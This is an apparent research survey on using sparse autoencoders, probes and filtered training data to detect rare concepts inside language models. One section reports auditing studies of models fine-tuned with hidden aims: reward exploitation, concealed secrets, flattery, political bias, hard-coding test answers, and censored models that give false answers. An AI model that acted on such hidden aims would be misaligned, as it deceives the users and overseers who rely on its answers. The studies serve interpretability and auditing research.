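Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, a pattern known as feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest has no related latents in that area.

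The earthquake latents suggest that the smallest dictionary missed some information in the activations, so an even larger dictionary might find rarer features. The eleven San Francisco latents, however, may only divide what one latent already covered into finer parts. Counting all eleven as discoveries could overstate how many separate features the model has.

The similarity cutoff doesn't always distinguish these cases. A sum of k perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.71 for two directions, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A latent that is only the sum of three latents in the smaller dictionary would therefore count as novel. Inserting it would reveal the mistake by making the reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues found that the cutoff predicts the effect of insertion reasonably well overall, but it is most likely to fail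 for latents with many broad parts, which might include a latent for a person.

### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed the Albert Einstein latent into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

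The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So the latents in a large dictionary seem to be partly built from the broader latents of a small one.

To test whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random, so the parts of an Einstein latent only had to fit Einstein better than an unrelated topic like rugby. Those parts would fit Johann Encke, a German astronomer with a comet named after him, almost as well.

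The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. It was unlikely to learn a part specific to Einstein, because it had only one meta-latent for every 21 latents, and a meta-latent for him alone would improve the reconstruction of just one of the 49,152 training examples. Anything unique to Einstein would end up in the reconstruction error, along with any shared parts the meta-SAE failed to learn. The experiment is good evidence that the Einstein latent overlaps with broader concepts, but it doesn't show that the latent is only their sum.

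### Absorption of a broad feature by a narrow one

We should expect this overlap even if the model has a component that it uses only for Einstein, because every mention of Einstein is also a mention of a scientist. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies what SAEs do in cases like this, where one feature always occurs with a broader one.

They began with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 1 came to point along the sum of both features, and the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present. The narrow latent had absorbed the broad feature. Reconstruction remained perfect, and the penalty for the pair fell from 2 to 1.41, as with the blue square. But here the SAE lowered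 the penalty without extra latents, so absorption can happen even in a small dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent usually was on S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

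They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. They suggest that absorption partly explains why latents often miss clear examples of their concept, as the latent for brain sciences did in Claude. A latent for "street" might be inactive on exactly the streets that have their own latents.

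Splitting does less harm when researchers can see it. In one SAE, one latent responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lower-case l. A researcher can still recover the broader feature by combining the two. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on, checking whether each addition noticeably improves the probe. Absorption is harder to notice because the main latent looks reliable until someone tests the exceptions.

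### Testing for a component of its own

Because of absorption, the Einstein decomposition would look much the same whether or not the model has a dedicated representation of him. Suppose a model represents our Camden street as s + c + u, where s stands for "street", c for "Camden" and u for this street alone. If the three are orthogonal and each has length 1, a single merged latent has length √3 ≈ 1.73, compared with a total of 3 for separate latents. A meta-SAE would find "street" and "Camden" in the merged latent, and it would find the same parts if the model had no u and the latent were only s + c.

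Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" suggests a way to distinguish the two. Switching off the latent for "short" greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the S direction from the latent and switched off only what remained, there was no significant effect, so the latent's influence on spelling came from its S component.

Leask and colleagues measured how well shared parts such as "scientist", "German" and "famous" rebuild the direction of the Einstein latent, but not what the rest of that direction does. To find out, researchers could combine the remainder and removal tests by subtracting only the remainder from the model's activations. If the model lost facts about Einstein but still answered questions about Encke and other German physicists, the remainder would be doing something specific to Einstein. If nothing changed, the model might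 represent Einstein as just a combination of the shared parts, or it might have another way to retrieve the same facts.

A combination of attributes can still function as a sort of concept. In an online discussion, Newgas argues that if a model represents an elephant entirely as attributes such as "grey", "big" and "mammal", one can reasonably say it has no fundamental notion of an elephant. To retrieve the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, the model would have to detect the whole combination. It could do this, but the same combination would recur in every part of the network that dealt with elephants. This suggests examining the weights that use a representation as well as the representation itself.

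### Designs that discourage merging

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the main SAE and a meta-SAE together. The main SAE incurs a penalty for each latent i that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ sets how close the reconstruction must be for the penalty to be high. The penalty is near 1 for a latent that looks like a combination of shared parts and near 0 for one that doesn't.

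On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. These gains are modest, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than their counterparts. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", whereas the new SAE separated "too hot" from "me too".

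With the strongest penalty Levinson tried, reconstruction error rose by 13–20% and the correlations went up instead of down. Levinson attributes this to forcing directions apart when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. OrtSAE, an earlier design, penalises similar directions whether or not they are combinations of other latents, so it might have the same problem with concepts that share parts.

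For our street, the ideal result would be separate latents for "street" and "Camden" and a third for u. However, the penalty could push a latent toward some other direction that is hard to rebuild but that the model doesn't use. Levinson's main examples are words with several meanings, which don't test whether this happens. Levinson also accepts that Einstein may deserve a dictionary entry even though the latent for him decomposes.

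Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside a larger one, and each must reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. This should reduce absorption, in which a broad latent fails to fire on cases that a narrower latent covers, because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct those cases without the narrow latents that only the largest one contains.

Every SAE design assumes something about how the model arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that these assumptions affect which concepts an SAE can detect, and that switching designs can reveal new concepts or hide ones that an earlier SAE found. A concept might therefore lack a latent because of the SAE's design.

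### Latents as pieces of a curve

Some latents may be neither dedicated directions nor sums of broader ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be broken down into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. A common possible example is the days of the week, which models can represent as points on a circle.

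Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model apparently uses the positions in between.

An SAE can represent such a curve with a small group of latents that span the space containing it, with the same latents active at every point. It can also use a separate latent for each stretch of the curve, as the small SAEs did when they divided a circle into arcs. Bhalla and colleagues call this second method tiling. They found that SAEs usually mix the two, splitting some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant latents.

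Tiling could produce a latent that appears to be dedicated to a rare concept. If a model represented places in London as positions on something like a map, an SAE might learn a latent that responded to one small patch containing our street. The latent could seem specific to the street even though the model represented the street only as a position. Removing the latent would tend to affect places nearby on the map, whereas removing a combination of "street" and "Victorian" would affect similar streets elsewhere. Some of the eleven latents for San Francisco might be tiles, but Templeton and colleagues did not test for this.

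### Whether separate training runs agree

If latents correspond to parts of the model, retraining an SAE from a different random start should find the same latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent strengths on each input, ignoring differences in the latents' order or sign.

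The dictionary alone doesn't always determine which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents on some inputs. For example, a dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" can reconstruct a blue square perfectly using either the "blue square" latent or the other two together. Two SAEs with this same dictionary could therefore differ in whether they activate "blue".

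Latents from TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different starting points had an average cosine similarity of 0.813 when matched one to one. But of the latents active in either run on a given token, only about 40% were active in both. Allowing negative strengths raised these figures to 0.873 and 63%. A more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but lowered agreement to 0.797 and 38%, so more accurate SAEs are not necessarily more repeatable.

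Leask and colleagues found more agreement between SAEs of the same size, where 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. Their standard was easier, since they looked for the closest latent without requiring a one-to-one match, and they used a different model and type of SAE. EleutherAI, a research group that also compared runs, suggests that agreement may depend on the design. It connects the disagreements to splitting and absorption, since several ways of absorbing features can give a similar loss. Bhalla and colleagues add that different runs may tile the same curve differently, so the dictionaries would disagree even though both describe the model correctly.

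In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result for rare concepts. They generated artificial activations in 768 dimensions from known features. The latents of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.982 to the true directions when there were 3,072 equally common features, but only 0.181 when there were 12,288. Recovery also fell when some features were much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real text.

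Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best few latents for each activation. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On four real language and vision models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. The models were all small, and they don't claim that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

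In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. But those features occurred independently, so the data had no pairs of broad and narrow features for which merging would lower the loss. In Chanin and colleagues' example, absorption lowers the loss from any starting point, so we would expect independent runs to make the same mistake. Agreement between runs is good evidence that a latent isn't an accident of one run, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all runs share.

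ConSDL still splits concepts in larger dictionaries. For an image model, one golden retriever latent in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. So a dictionary can be repeatable even if its latents can be split further.

### What to infer from a found or a missing latent

A clear description of what activates a latent is weak evidence that the latent is a feature of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that SAEs can get similar scores on the usual metrics whether the underlying model is trained or has random weights and has learned nothing. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more broadly that studying activations in isolation is likely to find features that describe statistical patterns in the activations,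 instead of the features that the model's computations use.

Some latents clearly respond to more than a name. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge latent was the most active on average in every language. It therefore can't be responding only to the spelling of the English name, but it could still represent a combination such as "suspension bridge" and "San Francisco", which translation would also preserve.

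A latent for a very rare concept may be stronger evidence of a dedicated component than a latent for a common one. In the street example, with λ = 0.1, suppose the dictionary already has latents for "street" and "Camden". If the model represents the street only as s + c, adding a merged latent lowers the loss per mention from 0.2 to about 0.14, a reduction of 0.06. If the representation also includes a component u of length 1, a dictionary without a latent for the street fails to reconstruct u, and the loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Adding a merged latent lowers this to about 0.17, a drop of 1.03. A street with such a component could therefore get its own latent at about one-seventeenth of the frequency that a pure combination would need.

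The advantage shrinks quickly if the component is small. With u of length 0.3, the saving is about 0.15, only two and a half times that of a pure combination. The calculation also assumes that the SAE finds the best solution, which the artificial tests suggest is unlikely for rare features. Still, it suggests measuring how common a known combination, such as a particular colour and a particular type of car, must be before an SAE learns a latent for it. If SAEs learn latents for entities at much lower frequencies, merging alone would be a poor explanation for those latents.

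A missing latent is informative only if the dictionary is large enough that we would expect it to contain one. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that even the largest dictionary for that model was far too small to include our Camden street, so the street would probably have no latent whether the model represented it with a dedicated direction, as a combination or not at all.

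## Searching for a chosen rare concept with labelled examples or selected text

A general dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 330 million alive latents to include one for our Camden street, and nearly all of them would represent other things. A researcher who already knows which concept matters can look for it directly by training a smaller dictionary on text about the subject or training a probe on labelled examples.

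### Dictionaries for a single subject

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made an early attempt at such a dictionary, a "specialised SAE". They took a small sample of text on a subject, used it to retrieve similar passages from a large general collection, and continued training an existing SAE on those passages. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAE, for the small open model Gemma 2B, had 16,384 latents.

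They compared several ways of choosing the passages. Keyword search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the sample's. It worked better, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. Another method, which needs more computation, favours passages whose effect on the SAE's weights resembles the sample's. It added little to dense retrieval.

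Retrieval makes a rare concept more common in the SAE's training text. Suppose a search through 10 billion tokens selects 13.9 million, including all 30 mentions of our street. The street's frequency rises from 3 to about 2,200 mentions per billion tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about 460,000 alive latents to include it. This assumes that the threshold depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text, not the model's, and that an SAE can learn a latent from 30 mentions.

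To measure the gain, Muhamed and colleagues sorted the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted a token as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that some latent promotes most. The specialised SAE covered a larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on all of OpenWebText, and many of those it covered were physics terms. But a latent can promote a token without detecting the concept behind it, and this measure can't count a street whose name takes several tokens.

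They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an SAE gains little by improving on a few unusual passages. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log [(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the average loss, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The average is 1.004, and the unusual example has a thousandth of the weight in a training step. With t = 2, the tilted loss is about 1.69 and the unusual example has about 75% of the weight.

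With more tilt, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the SAE covered, but the latents also became broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe the method as giving up some fine control over concepts for better detection. A broad latent that responds to a rare concept among many others is useful in a search, but it isn't evidence that the concept has its own direction. The tilted loss would also give extra weight to garbled text if the SAE reconstructed it badly.

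Their main practical test concerned gender, which is hardly a rare concept. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The classifier relied heavily on gender. They then switched off the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on whichever of four groups did worst (male and female professors, male and female nurses):

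| Worst-group accuracy | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionary, specialisation raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced the gain to half a point. The gain was larger with the small dictionary and held up better after retraining, probably because that dictionary lacked many of the relevant latents before specialisation.

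*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) improved on the method by training SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and some of their latents matched specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Explained variance is weak evidence for this, because rare diseases hardly affect it.

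In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left a general SAE unchanged and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, to reconstruct the first one's errors on text about a particular subject. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the explained variance on chemistry text from 57% to 72% and had almost no effect on general text. They also tried fine-tuning the whole SAE, as Muhamed and colleagues had done. On United Nations debates, the fine-tuned SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 77% for the pair of SAEs, but its explained variance on general text fell from 72% to 52%. That drop matters if a researcher wants to check that a latent for a rare concept stays inactive on unrelated text.

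### How many examples a probe needs

A probe learns a concept's direction from labelled examples, without a dictionary. When examples are scarce, SAE latents might help by replacing thousands of dimensions with a few meaningful ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan. Its SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

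They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. On average, including SAE probes among the options didn't improve results on new data, however few or unbalanced the training examples were.

When Kantamneni and colleagues let both kinds of probe use every token in a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 9% of tasks, up from 2% when both used only the last token. The figure had been about 20% when only the SAE probes could use every token.

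A single latent can also seem more general than it is. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On French translations the latent's AUC was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase for "living room". The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet passed a similar test, so researchers have to check each latent separately.

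These experiments don't give a minimum number of examples for a rare concept. A probe with thousands of dimensions could fit all 30 mentions of our street whatever the model represents, so we have to test it on mentions it wasn't trained on. If we train the probe on 20 of the mentions and it recognises the other ten, it could still miss up to 26% of future mentions, at 95% confidence.

We could write more examples, but if they include the street's name, the probe can succeed by detecting the name's tokens, even in a model whose training data never mentioned the street. A better test would include descriptions that don't name the street, and compare the results with those for an invented street and the next street along.

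Using the probe to search ordinary text is harder still. Suppose it catches every mention of the street and wrongly flags one token in 10,000. Its AUC would be at least 0.9999, but in a billion tokens it would flag the 3 real mentions and about 100,000 other tokens. Even the most unbalanced tasks in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments had 5% positive examples, or 50 million per billion.

### Properties that word associations already contain

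Linear probes can recover a city's coordinates or a person's year of death from a language model's activations, and some researchers take this as evidence that the model has something like a map or a timeline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented a name by averaging the vectors of its words, with no further processing.

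On a test with about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures, the static vectors explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death. Probes on Llama 2 explained 88–91% of the variance in coordinates. But most of the language models' advantage came from getting the country or century right, and none of the representations ordered places well within a country or people well within a century.

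Two people with the same name also get the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore tried fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, based on the words around links to each entry. These matched Pythia 2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

Texts about nearby places tend to mention the same languages, institutions and weather, so a probe can locate the places from these associations. It might place our street in north London because the street's name tends to appear near "Camden" and "canal", even if the model has no feature for location. These results don't rule out such a feature, and Barenholtz's comparison doesn't include experiments that intervene on the model. But the results do suggest running every probe on static vectors as well, and treating only the difference in performance as possible evidence that the model represents more than word associations.

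This control gets weaker as concepts get rarer. Only 63% of the historical figures had a vector for their Wikipedia entry, and a street without an article would have none. The remaining baseline, an average of the vectors for the words in the street's name, would contain so little information that almost any language model would do much better.

### Predicting a name from its parts

Another approach is to test whether the vector for a phrase can be predicted from the vectors for its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022) did this for 823,000 English phrases in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, using BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are all now old models. For a phrase x with parts a and b, the formula that generally worked best was

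r(x) ≈ α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β

where r is the model's vector for a piece of text. The two weights and the constant vector β are the same for all phrases. A phrase's compositionality score is the cosine similarity between its predicted and actual vectors.

Names of people, places and other entities scored lower than other phrases in all but one of the tested combinations of model and method for extracting a vector. In the exception, which used RoBERTa, "Alexander Hamilton" and "Edward Thompson" were among the least predictable two-word names, while "M. Bluthenzweig" and "Dr. Volgelstein" were among the most predictable. We would expect this if the model had stored something about Hamilton but could only add up the parts of an unfamiliar name. However, these are only four names, and Liu and Neubig note that abbreviated names tend to score higher anyway.

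The parts in this test are words, not broader concepts. A low score for "Alexander Hamilton" suggests that the model adds something when it processes the full name, but what it adds could be a combination of "American", "politician" and "eighteenth century". The scores mostly didn't match people's judgements of which phrases are compositional, so it isn't clear what a low score means.

The study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B gives some newer evidence that models add something to a full name. A more direct test for rare entities would be to predict an obscure physicist's vector from the vectors of other people with the same nationality, profession and period, then apply the removal test to the difference between the actual and predicted vectors.

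### Planting a concept and asking others to find it

Researchers can also plant a concept in a model, so that they know what a search should find. They fine-tune the model to have an unusual belief, secret or aim, then test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which the hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded the model's answers. Three of the four auditing teams found it.

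In other experiments, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a latent for "smile" was strongly active on many tokens of the model's hints, although the word never appeared in them.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave an auditing model a list of another model's active latents, ranked with extra weight on those that are rarely active. The list helped the auditor guess the other model's secrets, but it helped less than making that model continue from an opening such as "My secret is:".

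These secrets are poor substitutes for rare concepts. "Smile" is a common word, and the fine-tuning only gave the model a new use for it, so an SAE trained on the original model could easily have a suitable latent already. The experiment shows that an SAE can reveal an active concept that the model doesn't mention, but it doesn't test whether the SAE's dictionary covers rare concepts.

*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when another model generated varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Adding an SAE helped little overall, but it did help with one group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. In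 that group, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 1 without it and 15 with the text-continuation tool.

The SAE tool showed the agent which latents were active on 50 general prompts. A latent for a rare concept would probably be inactive on all of them, so this kind of search depends on the planted behaviour affecting ordinary conversation. The agent also sometimes failed to recognise the significance of the latents it saw. When a model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the tool showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

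### How planted concepts differ from natural ones

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found another reason for caution in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals by averaging the difference in activations over the first few tokens of web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

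Because nearly all the fine-tuning text was about one subject, the models had apparently learned to represent that subject all the time. Adding unrelated text mostly removed this trace, and when half the text was unrelated, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. However, some models then learned the planted facts less well. To avoid such a trace, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text for two of their three kinds of secret.

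Even with these precautions, a planted concept is extremely common in the last stage of training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama models using 40,000 documents about each fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages, so half of the documents were about the planted fact. By contrast, the model would have encountered our street three times in a billion tokens, spread throughout its training.

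Planted facts can still resemble natural knowledge in some respects. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to find a direction separating planted falsehoods from true statements, using all but one subject to train each probe and the remaining subject to test it. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. This result concerns how a model represents truth, so it doesn't show whether a planted entity has the same kind of representation as a natural one.

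*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models without planting anything in them. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them, but sometimes answer correctly. The models judged the truth of their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did, and linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate. This concealment developed in the models' ordinary training, but the subjects are famous. Most of these audits test for hidden things, but a model may hide something common or openly discuss something rare.

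A closer substitute for a rare concept would be an invented street, added to ordinary text at a few mentions per billion tokens before the model's main training. The researchers would know every mention, and could add other streets at higher frequencies to see how rare a street must be before each search method begins to fail. Training a large model from scratch for this would be expensive, but one run could include thousands of invented streets.

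### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Probes require labelled examples of the concept, and specialised SAEs require some text about the subject, so researchers must already have a concept or subject in mind to use either. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from whether the researcher has already chosen a concept. The negative results mostly come from tasks where the researcher specifies the concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players. SAEs are more useful when the researcher wants a list of possible concepts, for example to find out which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

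In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, and one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops. This led them to a flaw in the dataset that they hadn't been looking for: the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw if they had run it on millions of tokens and looked at where it responded most strongly. But that probe would reveal only the strongest pattern, whereas an SAE can reveal several separate ones.

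Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, "surprise" could be the unknown concept that predicts clicks, and a general dictionary may well have a latent for it. If the unknown concept is also rare, a general dictionary will probably leave it out, and the researcher has no examples to train anything more specialised.

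A specialised SAE partly avoids this problem, because the researcher has to name only the subject, not the concept. An SAE trained on chemistry text could reveal a latent for a compound that the researcher had never heard of. The compound would still have to appear often enough in the selected text, and the researcher would have to recognise that its latent was important among thousands of others.

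## Models from which a concept was withheld or removed

Researchers can plant a concept so that they know the model contains it, or they can train a model without the concept to test how well broader features can represent it. If models represent an obscure German physicist only through features such as "German" and "physicist", a model that never read about him still has those features and might combine them when a prompt requires it. If representing him also takes a dedicated component or facts about him, the broader features won't be enough.

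According to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), the ideal standard for tests of what models know is a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes a concept. The paper concludes that no true standard exists, and instead uses fictitious authors, whom no model can have read about. Removing every mention of a real concept is difficult. If the training text mentions our Camden street 45,000 times, a filter that catches 99% of the mentions leaves 450, which may be enough for a model to learn something about the street.

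### Filtering a subject out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest public experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with a public test of harmless facts from neighbouring subjects. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier restored some of the flagged documents.

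| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target facts, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Chance is about 25% on the first two rows. When the model scored each answer without seeing the others, filtering removed essentially all of the tested knowledge. In multiple-choice form, the filtered model still scored about ten points above chance. Some of that margin probably comes from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models may also have used general biology to rule out implausible options, which would be a modest example of recovering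 a withheld fact from broader knowledge.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. They left further training on the missing text, and supplying it in the prompt, for later work.

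They also found that adding a second check made the filtering worse, even though it used the classifier that had done best on artificial test documents. The model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. They hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. To identify these tokens, they used about 600 latents with medical descriptions from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were strongly active on it, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one latent was active on it. They then trained a classifier on these labels that needed much less compute.

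After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. However, when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a slight increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

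That sensitivity fits an older observation they recount about GPT-2, which picked up basic French from the few words of French in some of its English training documents. A model can apparently learn quite a lot about a subject from fragments inside documents about something else.

### What filtered models can still represent

Almost all of these results are test scores, which don't show whether the model lacks a direction for a concept, lacks facts about it or just can't produce the answer. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could study what ignorance looks like inside a model, which they list as an open question.

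Rathi and Radford used linear probes to look inside their models. A probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in ordinary ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. In the filtered models, probing was noticeably worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. So these models had something like a broad category for medicine but lacked much of the detail within it. Rathi and Radford suspect that the medical probe was separating tokens the model had trained on from tokens it hadn't. If so, the apparent category is closer to the familiarity signals in Gemma 2 than to a concept of medicine.

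The filtered models' answers also suggest that the models had learned the parts but not how to combine them. One answer was that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It is on the right subject and has the right grammatical form, but the relation between the two terms is wrong.

A cutoff date is a simpler way to withhold a concept than a subject filter. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes asking a model trained on historical text about terms such as "computer". In 1875, "computation" appeared mainly in actuarial tables and medical statistics, and the model went from calculation to mortality statistics to disease, ending with a description of an enlarged lung. It did not arrive at anything like a computer. The paper treats the answer as a constrained inference from the concepts the model had, but a chain of word associations would produce the same answer.

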